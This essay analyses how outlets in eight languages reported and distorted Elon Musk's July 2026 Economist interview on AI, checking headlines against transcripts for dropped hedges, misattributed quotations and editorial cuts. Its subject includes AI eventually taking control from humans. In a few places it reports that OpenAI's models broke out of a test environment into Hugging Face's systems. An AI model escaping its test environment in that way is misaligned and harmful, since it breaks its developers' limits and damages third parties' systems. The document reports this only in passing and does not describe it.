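# How the world's media reported and distorted Elon Musk's July 2026 Economist interview on AI

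## The interview and how it reached the public

On 23 July 2026 The Economist, a British weekly, published a 90-minute video interview with Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the magazine's editor-in-chief, interviewed him, mainly about artificial intelligence (AI). Musk guessed that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He said the most likely outcome was an "age of amazing abundance", in which machines supply more goods and services than people can use. News sites, blogs and forums then retold the conversation in at least eight languages. Some of them changed his claims. They presented a guess as a certainty, and they reported a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction as his current forecast, when it was an older figure of his that Minton Beddoes had put to him in a question.

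### The people and the setting

Musk has a large financial interest in AI. In February 2026 he folded xAI, his AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, into SpaceX. On 12 June SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time and raised about $75 billion, the largest such sale in history, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026). Musk kept roughly 85% of the votes. The prospectus estimated the total size of the markets SpaceX hopes to serve at $28.5 trillion. Tully (2026), in *How Elon Musk rewrote SpaceX's story*, calculated that AI accounts for 93% of that sum, with rockets and satellites making up the rest. Tesla is also building humanoid robots, which Musk expects to do most physical work.

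When Musk predicts what AI will do, he is also describing the future of his own products. The Economist noted that his decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests". That is a fair point, but self-interest explains his prediction of abundance better than his view that people will probably not be in charge in ten years, which is unlikely to appeal to shareholders.

He also has a long and quarrelsome history with the rest of the industry. He co-founded the AI company OpenAI with Sam Altman, who now runs it, and later lost a court case against him. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking for AI development to slow down. He sounded surprisingly cheerful by comparison in July 2026, and several reports made this change of mood their main subject.

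The timing also helped, because this was Musk's first extended interview since the stock market listing, and SpaceX's value had by then fallen from a peak of $2.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* adds that he had been avoiding conventional journalists and had cancelled an interview with the business channel CNBC earlier that month.

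Minton Beddoes worked as an economist at the International Monetary Fund before she joined The Economist in 1994, and she has edited it since 2015. She pressed Musk on how an economy without paid work would function. She also read his past statements back to him, and some of the most quoted material in the coverage comes from these questions rather than his answers.

The two met at Tesla's factory in Texas. Basenor's *The Economist's Musk Interview* (2026), a post on a Tesla accessories shop's blog, places them in the main lobby on Monday 20 July, three days before publication.

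### Three published forms

The Economist released the conversation in three main forms, and they do not contain the same things.

The longest version is The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, made for The Insider, the magazine's interview programme. It opens with AI, then covers Musk's time in government, his views on Europe and immigration, and his dislike of the press.

On the same day, the magazine released a clip of about ten and a half minutes, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), taken from roughly the first 27 minutes of the conversation. The rest of the title, "humans will no longer be in control in ten years", is The Economist's wording and is firmer than Musk's answer. One transcript site recorded more than 255,000 views for the clip.

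The third form is a written article by The Economist, which the Australian news site The Nightly republished as *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. In it, the magazine summarises and judges the interview in its own voice, with only short quotations from Musk. The Economist also has a podcast episode, *Elon Musk's vision for AI*, in which someone reads an article about the interview aloud.

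| Statement | Full interview | Short clip | Written article |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years | yes | yes | yes |
| People will probably not be in charge in ten years | yes | yes | no, only that AI will "eventually" control almost everything |
| A 10 to 20% chance that killer robots wipe out humanity (raised by Minton Beddoes) | yes | yes | no |
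| Rival companies should test each other's new models before release | yes | yes | yes |
| Money will not matter in 2036 | yes | no | yes |
| Britain is heading for civil war | yes | no | yes |

These differences let us guess which source a reporter used. A piece that gives the 10 to 20% figure but doesn't mention money or Britain probably rests on the clip. *Elon Musk on AI*, a post by SmokingJoe (2026) on the American forum Free Republic, fits this pattern, and it confirms the guess by linking to the clip and giving its time stamps. *马斯克最新访谈*, an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, doesn't link to the clip but covers its topics in nearly the same order: the five years, the chimpanzees, the robots, the rocket that might explode, and the proposal for mutual testing.

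### From 23 July to September

The earliest time-stamped report is from Pakistan: The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026), which went online at 18:48 local time (13:48 GMT) on 23 July. It cites the BBC, so it was already partly second-hand. A little over an hour later, Sawyer Merritt, who posts Tesla news on Musk's platform X, announced the interview there. Basenor gives that post as its only source. Gizmodo covered the whole conversation the same day, and the Free Republic post followed in the evening, California time.

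On 24 July the story reached the trade press and began to appear in languages other than English. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) listed predictions under a headline about AI being inevitable. Augustin's article *The Economist* (2026), on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, led with a question he credited to the magazine: should you be afraid of Elon Musk? The Wallstreetcn article was also online by then.

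Copies appeared over the weekend. On 26 July the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网) carried *马斯克：AI浪潮无法阻挡，中国终将领跑* (2026), headlined with the prediction that China will take the lead in AI and humans will no longer dominate the world in ten years. Sina credited the text to another account. The same headline and text appeared, undated, in the traditional characters used in Taiwan as cnyes' *馬斯克:AI浪潮無法阻擋,中國終將領跑* (2026). In Russia, also on 26 July, АПН's *Илон Маск рассказал "Экономисту", что наступит век всеобщего изобилия* (2026) linked to the short clip.

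By Monday 27 July, Népszava had published a Hungarian version, *Elon Musk* (2026), and El Economista had published an Argentine one, *Elon Musk anticipó el fin del dinero y del trabajo* (2026), advertised as containing a hundred of Musk's most powerful phrases. The Chinese business site Huxiu reposted a WeChat article that day, 虎嗅网's *马斯克预测AI五年内超越人类智能，十年后人类丧失主导权* (2026). That article and the text on cnyes both wrongly give the publication date, 23 July, as the date of the conversation.

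On 28 July, the Italian newspaper Il Foglio called the interview a must-read in *Elon Musk’s version* (2026). The next morning Huxiu reposted a second WeChat text, 席's essay *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟* (2026), about eight ways the interview relates to the reader's job, savings and pension. Another portal, iFeng, posted the same essay about an hour later.

After that, the pace slowed. A Japanese newsletter had posted a translation of the full interview, *イーロン・マスク インタビュー(全文)* (futurexlab, 2026), by 12 August, and the Sri Lankan magazine Business Today had published *Inside Elon Musk’s Mind* by 1 September.

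The eighteen reports are in eight languages: six in English, six in Chinese, and one each in Swedish, Russian, Hungarian, Spanish, Italian and Japanese. Il Foglio counts as Italian here, although the quotations come from its own AI-translated English edition. At least fifteen reports were online by 29 July, and the undated copy on cnyes may have been too.

Eleven of the eighteen items did not start from the full interview. The Free Republic post, АПН and, judging by its contents, Wallstreetcn relied on the clip. The News International relied on the BBC's account, Basenor on Merritt's post, and Augustin on The Economist's own write-up. The other five reposted Chinese texts that first appeared elsewhere. The sample is too small and haphazard to represent the world's press, but it shows how a single wording could spread widely without anyone checking the video.

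Secondhand coverage was not necessarily inaccurate, though. Sina and cnyes published the same text, which has an excited introduction and then a translated transcript, so readers could check the introduction against Musk's answers. Gizmodo followed the whole conversation but still wrote that Musk "insisted" AI will exceed human intelligence in five years, when he had offered the number as a guess.

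### How the comparison works

Judging a report requires comparing it with the recording on five points: who made the claim, how certain they were, by when they expected it to happen, what it was about, and what the report placed next to it. A difference on any of the first four counts as a distortion if it changes the claim. Shortening or paraphrasing without changing the claim does not. The fifth matters because the material around an accurate sentence can still make it misleading. The News International, for example, quotes Musk's remarks correctly but places them beside OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into another company's systems, a subject he was not discussing.

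Advanced Television's list says that in five years "AI compute will exceed the sum of all human intelligence". It names the right speaker and gets the date close enough, though it drops Musk's "roughly". But it changes his "may" to "will", and it refers to compute, or processing power, when Musk was talking about intelligence. The next item on the list, the age of abundance, leaves out his proviso that a world war could prevent it. None of this is outrageous in a brief trade item whose introduction calls the whole list "predictions", but the line about compute is not what Musk said.

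Hedges such as "may", "roughly", "I guess" and "unlikely" limit a claim, but they are short and sound like filler, so editors short of space cut them first. Headline and text therefore need separate checks. For example, Népszava's opening sentence keeps the Hungarian word for "roughly" before the five-year figure, but its headline drops it.

A frame is the angle that shapes what readers think a story is about. Gizmodo framed the 90-minute interview as a story about a man who cannot bear ordinary questions, Sina as one about China's rise, and Il Foglio as one about an entrepreneur worth studying despite his politics. The interview supports each of these frames to some degree. Choosing a frame is ordinary journalism, and it becomes a distortion only when the frame changes one of the claims being reported.

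The transcripts also need some care, since machines made them. In the transcript of the full interview, Musk names a "massive global pandemic" and then, after a stray full stop, "war" as things that could derail abundance. The clip's transcript renders the same words as "massive global thermonuclear war", which must be right, because he immediately goes on to speak of World War III. But the clip's transcript also attributes to Minton Beddoes a long passage about founding OpenAI that can only be Musk's. Anyone who relied on its speaker labels would fail the first of the five tests through no fault of their own.

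Reporters often treated loss of control and extinction as the same thing. Loss of control means that AI, not people, decides what happens, while extinction means that all human beings die. Someone can expect the first without the second, and Musk appears to. He doubts that people will be in charge, but he hopes for an AI that "wants us to be happy and prosper". When Minton Beddoes reminded him of his old prediction that people would at best be AI's pet Labradors, he replied that Labradors are pretty happy creatures.

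Minton Beddoes used the last term, P(doom), in the interview. It is informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability (the P) that AI will end humanity or do comparable harm. It has no agreed definition, so two people who both answer "10%" may have in mind different disasters and different deadlines, or no deadline at all. Readers therefore learn very little from a headline that gives a P(doom) without its question and date.

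## What Musk said about AI, passage by passage

Musk talked about AI for most of the first 41 minutes of The Economist's full interview and returned to it in the last two minutes. Times such as 6:28 count from the start of that recording.

### Five years, ten years and abundance

Minton Beddoes opened by asking what the world will be like in ten years "if you succeed". Musk's first predictions therefore describe a future in which his plans succeed. The short clip begins after this question, so its viewers don't hear the condition.

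Musk was surer of his ten-year forecast for AI than of his five-year one. He said at 0:46 that he would "expect" AI to be "far greater than the sum of human intelligence" in ten years, then added that it "may" pass that mark in around five. When Minton Beddoes repeated the number as a question, he answered, "Roughly five years is my guess." The clip includes the five-year guess but leaves out the ten-year forecast.

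Musk never said how to add up the intelligence of all people, or how anyone would notice that AI had overtaken it. The closest he came was to say that AI would be able to do everything better than humans, "apart from being human, perhaps". At 28:34 Minton Beddoes summed up his view as more artificial intelligence "than any human being" in ten years. On its face, that is a much lower threshold than the intelligence of all people combined, but Musk did not correct her.

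Asked at 1:29 what life would be like, Musk called an age of abundance "the most likely outcome" and admitted that this might sound preposterous. His one explicit condition was that there is no third world war.

Musk explained his reasoning for the prediction between 2:44 and 3:46. He said an economy is the production of goods and the provision of services. AI already supplies intelligence, he said, but it mostly stays inside computers because it lacks end effectors, the hands or tools a machine uses to act on things. Humanoid robots would provide them, and vast numbers of robots combined with vast amounts of intelligence would create a "quasi-infinite economy". A minute later, he concluded from this that money won't matter in 2036.

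Musk moves rather quickly from "many robots" to "almost no limits". Robots need energy, materials and somewhere to work. He said at 19:04 that power and cooling are holding AI back today, and his answer was to put data centres in space.

Risk came up early, and Musk probably mentioned it first. At 4:27 one speaker says there are "some risks, too", and the other replies, "We'll come to those." The transcript has no speaker labels here, but the reply only makes sense coming from the interviewer.

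Minton Beddoes then asked whether he would sell the robots or keep control of them. Musk said at 5:40 that it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself. He thought people could try to give it good values so that it cares about humanity, and that it probably would. He said the most important thing for safety was for AI to be "maximally truth-seeking" and curious. If it was, he said, "I think it will foster humanity." He jokingly attributed this view to his "biological neural net", meaning it was a hunch.

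He didn't explain why a curious machine would be kind. Three months later he gave more of the argument to his biographer Walter Isaacson, according to Huxiu's Chinese selection from that conversation. The text is translated and condensed, so it conveys his argument but not his exact words. He argued that a model that has to treat two contradictory statements as true will break down, like HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*. HAL has orders to deliver the crew and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and kills them because that satisfies both orders. The selection's summary adds a second reason, that an AI curious about the universe would see human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution. The first reason is better. The second shows at most that AI would want to keep some people around, since a collector also values specimens without caring much whether they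 are happy.

### "I think it is unlikely"

At 6:28 Minton Beddoes asked the question that gave the clip its title: "You're sure that humans will no longer be in control in 10 years' time?" Musk replied, "I think it is unlikely." He added that when the gap in intelligence is that large, it is hard to imagine the chimpanzees being in charge.

Taken strictly, this answer means the opposite of what everyone reported. The question was whether humans will no longer be in control. If "it" refers to that loss of control, Musk was saying that it is unlikely and that people will probably still be running things in 2036. But "it" could also refer to humans being in control, in which case he was predicting that they probably won't be.

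The second reading is almost certainly right. Musk introduced the chimpanzees with "in the same way", and in his comparison people are the chimpanzees. Less than a minute earlier, he had called it vanity to think he could control such an AI. At 40:25, talking about his control over the direction of his companies, he said that control would matter only until "the AI is so smart that it's in charge". Minton Beddoes evidently understood him this way too, because she replied "I'm really struck by this", which would be a strange response if she thought he meant people would stay in control.

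Gizmodo also took him to mean that humans will no longer be in charge. 赵, writing for Wallstreetcn, removed the difficulty by reversing the question. In that version, someone asks Musk whether humans will still be in control in ten years, and he says it's unlikely. This changes the wording of the question but preserves the meaning of his answer.

The clip's title omits the uncertainty in Musk's answer. Minton Beddoes introduced the ten-year timeframe, but Musk gave a similar one at the end of the interview, when he said AI and robots would "dominate everything" in less than ten years.

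Musk's chimpanzee comparison contains a mistake. He said that the difference between AI and humans is vastly greater than the difference between AI and chimpanzees, which would make chimpanzees smarter than humans. He must have meant to compare it with the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The same mistake appears in the transcripts of both videos and in 赵's Chinese version, so Musk probably made it himself, rather than the transcription software.

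The comparison doesn't settle how the more powerful side behaves. People have destroyed much of the chimpanzees' forest but have also set up reserves for them. In Huxiu's summary of the October conversation, Musk chose the reserve, with AI watching humans from a distance rather than actively ruling them. In July he described a more comfortable future. At 33:51 he recommended the Culture novels of Iain Banks, in which machines called Minds run a rich interstellar society and people live in it much as they please. Minton Beddoes objected that humans have no agency in that future. "They have agency," Musk said, and when she called it minimal compared with that of the Minds, he added, "In their small way." He seems to expect people to lose control but live well.

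The clip *Elon Musk on AI* makes this harder to see. In the full interview, more than four minutes separate the abundance prediction from the question about control. Those minutes include the passage on good values, which Minton Beddoes refers to when she starts her question with "let's unpack that". The clip cuts straight from abundance to control, so it keeps Musk's prediction that people will lose their place at the top but omits the reason he had just given for being fairly calm about it.

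### Three questions about risk

Minton Beddoes next reminded Musk how worried he used to be. When she brought up the 2023 letter asking for a slowdown, he played down his part, calling himself one of about 500 signatories.

At 8:05 she said that Musk had put the chance of "killer robots wiping out humanity" at 10 to 20% on US senator Ted Cruz's podcast the year before, and asked whether he had changed his view. He had also given that range at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*.

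Musk said he still thought there was risk ("It's not zero"), but he had come to the "philosophical conclusion" that he should look on the bright side, since he saw no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. He didn't think a stop button existed, but said that at times he sort of thinks that perhaps even if there were one, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for all. He hedged that statement four times, with "at times", "sort of", "perhaps" and "probably".

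Minton Beddoes introduced the phrase about a ride at 9:03, when she said Musk seemed to have decided that AI was inevitable and that one should hope for the best and "go for the ride". He answered, "Yes, pretty much," and changed the phrase to "Let's enjoy the ride."

She tried again at 9:37, asking directly whether he thought there was still a 10 to 20% chance that killer robots would mean the end of humanity, which she called a high P(doom). Musk replied that in the long run we're all dead, and began talking about the heat death of the universe, the far-future state in which everything has cooled to the same temperature and nothing more can happen. He said that if that is how it all ends, "it really is all about the journey".

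Minton Beddoes pointed out that ten years is not very far away, and asked her third question at 10:24. If the chance was 10 to 20% in ten years, would he board one of his own rockets with the same odds of it blowing up and killing him? She had not put a date on the 10 to 20% in her first two questions, and Musk hadn't given one either.

"Yes," he said, "but let's say you can't do anything about it." The second half is unclear, but he seems to have been changing her example from a rocket he could refuse to board to one that is leaving with him on it regardless. He went on to say that the only thing left is to "minimize the probability of the bad outcome".

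He then explained how he came to this view. He said he had stayed out of AI for a long time. He created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which at the time had "more or less a monopoly", and people from OpenAI later left to found Anthropic, which he now considers the leader in the field. His attempt to balance the industry had therefore sped it up, and he said this "wasn't really my intention". Since everything seemed to lead to faster AI, he could be sad about it or join in.

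This is an incomplete reason for building AI oneself, because one man's failure to slow the industry doesn't mean that governments and companies acting together would fail too. Musk apparently doesn't quite believe they would, since a few minutes later he proposed that rival companies review each other's models and that governments limit the release of dangerous ones. The rocket is also a poor comparison, though that isn't his fault. A person who boards a rocket risks his own life, while a 10 to 20% chance of the end of humanity would fall on everybody, including people who don't want to take that risk.

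### Whether he accepted the 10 to 20%

Minton Beddoes put the figure to Musk three times, and he never repeated, corrected or rejected it. Several writers took this as agreement, and that reading has some support. Musk had given the figure himself before. He said he "still" thought there was risk, and he answered the rocket question without complaining about the odds. People who have dropped a well-known opinion usually say so when an interviewer reads it out to them.

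But nothing he said commits him to the number. "Not zero" could describe a 20% risk or a risk of one in a thousand. His "yes" answered a question that began with "if", so he could say what he would do at those odds without believing they were the real ones. He was asked for his present estimate only once, at 9:37, and he changed the subject. At 37:39 he spoke of "some risk". According to Huxiu, he said in the October conversation that the existential threat remained and that he had never denied it, but his answer again included no figure.

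A reporter can fairly write only that Musk confirmed there was a risk and did not say whether he still puts it at 10 to 20%. 赵 came close to this in the body of the Wallstreetcn article, writing that Musk did not deny the risk. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) went further, with a headline saying Musk "Accepts 20% Chance of AI Annihilation". "Accepts" could mean that he agreed with the estimate, which the interview doesn't support. It could also mean that he would be willing to live with such a chance. The rocket answer gives that reading some support, though he was speaking hypothetically and the range started at 10%.

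CEOInterviews.AI, which transcribed the clip, also published a summary in which Musk "maintained" that the chance is 10 to 20%. The site advertises this summary as checked against its transcript, but in the transcript the figure appears only in the interviewer's questions.

### Jobs, terror and the singularity

After discussing competitor review and Chinese AI from 12:08 to 27:33, the two turned to work, where Musk hedged much less. At 29:11 he predicted a "bumpy road", since in his view no job will remain that people do better than AI. He expected jobs done at a computer or on the phone to go first. He claimed that AI already writes software better than at least 90% of professional engineers and expected it to reach what he calls "Stockfish level", after a chess program that no human can beat. When Minton Beddoes asked whether this applied beyond software, he said, "Everything, everything."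 He gave no year, saying only "very soon" for digital jobs. He said people could still work if they liked, just as some grow their own vegetables although the shop has better ones.

His mood was less settled than "enjoy the ride" suggests. At 37:23 he said that he had gone "from exhilaration to terror regarding AI", sometimes within a single day. Minton Beddoes asked where he was right now. He didn't quite answer, but he rejected the idea that he was Candide, the young man in Voltaire's satire whose tutor teaches him that all is for the best. He said he was not claiming that everything would be great with no risk, and added, "I'm saying there is some risk."

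Near the end of the interview, while defending his political views, Musk said he has a very good "batting average" and that what he predicts will come to pass, but "maybe not exactly in the timing that I thought" (1:21:58). The remark covers his predictions in general, so anyone who quotes his dates for AI should probably keep it in mind.

Minton Beddoes's last real question, at 1:23:27, was whether he was more confident about AI or about politics. Musk brought up the singularity, the point after which machine intelligence changes the world too fast for people to foresee anything. He compared it to a black hole, "because you don't know what's going to happen after that". He closed by saying that civil war in Britain was probably 20 years away and that the "AI robot singularity is 10 years away".

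Musk's claim that nobody can know what happens after the singularity is hard to reconcile with his claim at the start of the interview that the most likely outcome is abundance. He also seems to use the word "singularity" loosely. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a post he wrote that Wednesday, two days after the recording: "We are in the Singularity."

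### How far to trust the transcripts

Cockatoo, a transcription service, made the transcript of the full interview, which doesn't name the speakers and sometimes runs two of them together. CEOInterviews.AI's transcript of the clip does name them, but not always correctly. The places where the differences or errors affect what Musk said about AI are these:

| Time in full interview | Full interview's transcript | Clip's transcript | Most likely reading |
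|---|---|---|---|
| 1:35 | "pandemic", then a separate "war" | "thermonuclear war" | thermonuclear war |
| 6:52 | humans as an evolved form of chimpanzee, no speaker named | the same, given to the interviewer | Musk is speaking |
| 8:05 | Minton Beddoes dates the 10 to 20% to "last year" and names Cruz's podcast | neither the date nor the podcast | she said both, and the clip probably cuts them |
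| 10:38 | "let's say you can't do anything about it" | the same without "let's say" | Musk said "let's say" |
| 10:38 | trying to minimise the bad outcome, no speaker named | the same, given to the interviewer | Musk is speaking |
| 12:41 | rivals could "recommend poisoning" | not in the freely available part | "recommend pausing" |

The most serious mistake concerns the line about minimising the bad outcome, which the clip's labels give to Minton Beddoes. With that line taken from him, Musk boards the rocket, says that nothing can be done, and stops there, which makes him sound much more fatalistic than he was. 赵 attributes the line to Musk and also includes the reference to thermonuclear war.

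Most of the other errors affect names and unusual words. In the transcript of the full interview, Sam Altman becomes "Ullman", Meta becomes "Amado", and Musk denies that anyone died "because of drugs" when he was evidently talking about DOGE, the cost-cutting office he ran in the American government. These errors are easy to spot. The short, common words that show how certain Musk was are more reliable, since both transcripts have "may exceed", "roughly five years is my guess", "I think it is unlikely" and "not zero". The Economist's written article also has "may".

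Where the machine transcripts omit small words, they tend to make Musk sound slightly more definite than he was. Gizmodo's reporter heard "a sort of a quasi-infinite economy", but the transcript leaves out "sort of". Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Musk on setting aside personal differences "for the good of the world type of thing", and the transcript omits the last three words.

Sina's version needs a stronger warning because the text at its end, labelled the original English transcript, is not in Musk's words. In it, Musk says that humans will "probably no longer be the dominant force on the planet", a phrase he didn't use. It also puts the five-year guess, the ten-year claim and the chimpanzees all in his first answer, and leaves out his slip about the chimpanzees. The Chinese dialogue above it includes an exchange, absent from the full interview, in which Musk names 2028 as the target for landing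 people on Mars. Readers couldn't use the English text to check Sina's excited introduction against what Musk actually said.

### What never came up

The transcript of the full interview runs to 1:24:59, matching the almost 85 minutes reported by El Economista, so the "90 minutes" is a rounded figure and the transcript is not missing its ending. Three subjects that later coverage linked to the interview do not come up in it.

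Musk talks about money at some length but doesn't mention Bitcoin or any other cryptocurrency. The closest he comes is at 35:46, when he says governments no longer print money but "create money in the database". He was talking about ordinary government money and inflation.

Musk doesn't mention the incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that the interview took place on the Monday, before OpenAI made the breach public. OpenAI comes up only as the company he helped to found and then fell out with.

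Musk also does not say that humanity will be extinct by 2036. The phrases about wiping out humanity and the end of humanity are all Minton Beddoes's, and she also combined 10 to 20% with ten years. The only deaths Musk himself gives a time for come "in the long run", before or with the end of the universe. In the first minute, when he worked out that they were talking about 2036, Minton Beddoes said she hoped they would both be around. Someone, apparently Musk, answered, "Most likely we will be." This was small talk between two middle-aged people, not a forecast about AI, but it is the only thing in the interview close to a statement about who will be alive that year.

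## How guesses became certainties

The Economist itself dropped the first hedge. Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, and he answered, "I think it is unlikely" that they would be. The magazine then gave its clip, *Elon Musk on AI*, a title that ends "humans will no longer be in control in ten years". That ending is her question without its opening words, "You're sure that", and it states as certain an outcome that Musk had described only as probable.

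Minton Beddoes's question already went further than anything Musk had said. In The Economist's full interview, he had just called it vanity to think that he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself, and he gave no date. She changed "I" to "humans", added the ten years she had set at the start of the conversation, and asked if he was sure. Interviewers often put a strong version of a view to a guest to see how much of it he will accept. Musk accepted most of it, but the title attributes all of it to him.

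The Economist worded the video's description and chapter heading more carefully than its title. The description has Musk "thinks that humans will no longer be in control", which at least marks this as an opinion, and the chapter heading is a question: "Will humans be in control in ten years?" The page therefore gave viewers three levels of certainty, with the highest in the title, the part most likely to be passed on when someone shares the video. SmokingJoe copied that title unchanged to Free Republic in *Elon Musk on AI*, but the summary below it, in which Musk "expresses doubt" that humans will remain in control, is closer to the recording.

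"Humans unlikely to be in control in ten years" would have kept Musk's own word, "unlikely", and been three characters shorter, so lack of room doesn't explain the wording.

There is still a decent case for the title. The chimpanzee comparison and Musk's later remark about an AI "so smart that it's in charge" both imply that he expects people to lose control. Readers will probably also take "will" after a man's name and a colon as a prediction, since they know that nobody can be certain about 2036. The title gets the direction of his view right but overstates how sure he was, which is a mild distortion that could have been avoided.

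### What the editors cut

The editors condensed about 27 minutes of conversation into ten and a half, and two of their cuts affect how the control question sounds.

The larger cut removes the preceding four minutes, including Musk's reasons for being fairly calm and the remark that prompted the question. In the full interview, "You're sure" responds to what Musk has just said about not being able to control such an AI. In the clip, it follows Minton Beddoes's comment that his message is one of "optimism and excitement about the future", and he has not yet said anything about who will be in control. A viewer could easily suppose that he had confidently announced the end of human control elsewhere and that she was checking whether he meant it.

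The smaller cut comes just after Musk's remark that people are evolved chimpanzees. More than a minute passes between that remark and the question about killer robots in the full interview, but about 15 seconds in the clip. The cut removes, among other things, his cheerful reply about Labradors. Without it, the conversation moves almost directly from people losing control to robots wiping them out, two outcomes that Musk treated as separate.

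Neither cut looks like an attempt to make Musk seem gloomier. Most of the four minutes concerns how his companies will earn money, which a short video on AI can do without. The passage on good values comes at the end of an answer about selling robots and was probably cut with the rest of it. The editors left the answers in their original order and kept "may exceed", "my guess", "I think it is unlikely" and "Let's enjoy the ride". Over the full ten minutes, Musk comes across as more cheerful and less certain than the title suggests.

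### A test for shortened forecasts

Every headline leaves something out, so readers need a way to tell whether it has also changed the speaker's claim. With forecasts, it helps to imagine that the predicted date has arrived. If the headline could then be wrong when the speaker was right, or the reverse, it has changed his claim.

If people are still running things in 2036, the clip's title would be plainly wrong, while Musk could point out that he had only called this unlikely. If AI is in charge by then, both the title and his answer hold up. The fault is fairly small because the two differ in accuracy only in the outcome Musk thought less probable.

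The test is too strict in one respect. A claim that something "may" happen is almost impossible to get wrong, since the chance could be one in a hundred, so a reporter who copied every "may" would make forecasters hard to hold to account. Musk said that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence, but he also said that roughly five years was his guess. A guess is a best estimate, so it is fair to hold him to it. The reporter can show the uncertainty by writing "Musk guesses", "Musk expects" or "Musk predicts" instead. These verbs mark the claim as a forecast, so "will" does little harm after them.

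### From "may" to "will"

*Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) covered the interview for Business Matters, a British magazine for small firms. The headline changes what Musk said in three ways.

The most obvious is "will" for "may". Editors often cut hedges to save space, but here the hedge is the shorter word.

The change to "within five years" is less noticeable. Musk said "around" and "roughly", so his guess would still be fairly accurate if AI reached that point in 2032, but a five-year deadline would have passed. The Economist made the same change in its written article, though it kept "may".

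Third, the headline drops "the sum of", which makes the claim smaller. Surpassing human intelligence could mean outthinking one person, while Musk meant everyone's intelligence combined. If AI in 2031 is cleverer than any individual but not than all of humanity combined, the headline will be right on its most natural reading and Musk's guess will be wrong. The headline therefore makes Musk sound more certain than he was, about a smaller claim than he made.

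The magazine had Musk's wording right, and readers saw it if they continued past the headline. Directly below the headline, Ingham quotes him as saying that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence", and she keeps his stumble over "about and around five years". The description written for search engines also has "may". In the article she adds her own caution, telling business owners what follows "if Musk is even roughly right".

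Gizmodo made the forecast sound firmer by writing that Musk "insisted" on the five years. The article uses forms of "insist" for him six times, on subjects from AI to garden tomatoes. The word suits his claim about money, which he made flatly and called a prediction. It doesn't suit "Roughly five years is my guess", and it suits his remark about the novelist Iain Banks even less. When Minton Beddoes said that Banks was a socialist with a very different political philosophy, Musk replied, "I'm not sure I would entirely agree with that." Gizmodo wrote that Musk insisted Banks wasn't a socialist. Each case is small, but together they make Musk seem equally stubborn about everything, which fits the article's portrait of someone melting down.

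Writers and software probably dropped Musk's hedges independently, because a forecast is tidier without them. There is little evidence that the clip's title was to blame. Only the Free Republic post plainly copies it. Gizmodo's reporter followed the whole conversation and wrote "in charge", Musk's phrase from the chimpanzee comparison, where the title has "in control". The two hedges also disappeared separately. The title drops Musk's doubt about who will be in control. The summary that CEOInterviews.AI attached to its transcript of the clip keeps that doubt, with humans who will "likely" no longer be in control, but changes his "may exceed" to "will exceed". The summary on Free Republic does the same. Writers and software relying on the title would have repeated its error.

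A headline could also drop a hedge that the subheading kept. The Argentine site iProfesional's *Elon Musk predijo cuándo los humanos perderán el control total* (2026) uses "will lose" in the headline and "could lose" in the subheading. Sina's *马斯克预测5年内AI或超越人类* (2026), by contrast, keeps the hedge in its headline with a single character, 或 ("may").

Outlets could have written strong headlines without removing Musk's hedges, because he made plenty of unhedged statements. He said "Money won't matter in 2036" and that AI "will be able to do any job" better than a person. He was less sure about the five years and who would be in charge. Reports that make him sound equally sure of everything hide this difference from readers trying to judge which forecasts he would stand by.

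The table compares the recording with what appeared in print, including two headlines that shortened his words fairly.

| Report | Recording | Published wording | What changed | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Elon Musk on AI*, title | "I think it is unlikely" | "humans will no longer be in control in ten years" | "unlikely" became "will no longer" | Right direction, too certain |
| Ingham, headline | "may exceed the sum of human intelligence"; "roughly five years" | "will surpass human intelligence within five years" | "may" became "will", "roughly" became "within", "the sum of" went | Changed claim, corrected just below |
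| Gizmodo, text | "Roughly five years is my guess" | "insisted" | the verb | Changed claim |
| Advanced Television, first item | "AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence" | "AI compute will exceed the sum of all human intelligence" | "may" became "will", "AI" became "AI compute" | Changed claim |
| Advanced Television, headline | Minton Beddoes: "it's inevitable"; Musk: "Yes, pretty much" | "AI is inevitable", in quotation marks | the speaker | Fair paraphrase, false quotation |
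| The News International, headline | "Let's enjoy the ride" | "enjoy the ride", in quotation marks | nothing | Fair quotation |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, headline | rivals should get a week or two to test new models | models "should face peer review from rival labs before release" | the time allowed went | Fair shortening |

The line about compute may have come from later in the interview. At 19:04 Musk said that leadership in AI depends on "how much AI compute do you have", meaning chips and the electricity to run them. Someone working from notes could have merged that with his five-year guess. The merged claim makes little sense, because processing power can't exceed intelligence, which is a different kind of thing. It also sounds more measurable than what Musk said, since engineers can count chips.

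### Words in quotation marks

Advanced Television ran the headline *Musk: "AI is inevitable"*, but "inevitable" was Minton Beddoes's word. She told Musk that he seemed to have decided "it's inevitable". He agreed, "pretty much", but then put it differently, saying that there "seems to be just inexorable progress" in AI and robots.

The headline is reasonable as a paraphrase, since Musk accepted her description and added that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to. The body of the article presents the same idea without quotation marks, as a conclusion he had reached about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The headline would have been accurate without quotation marks.

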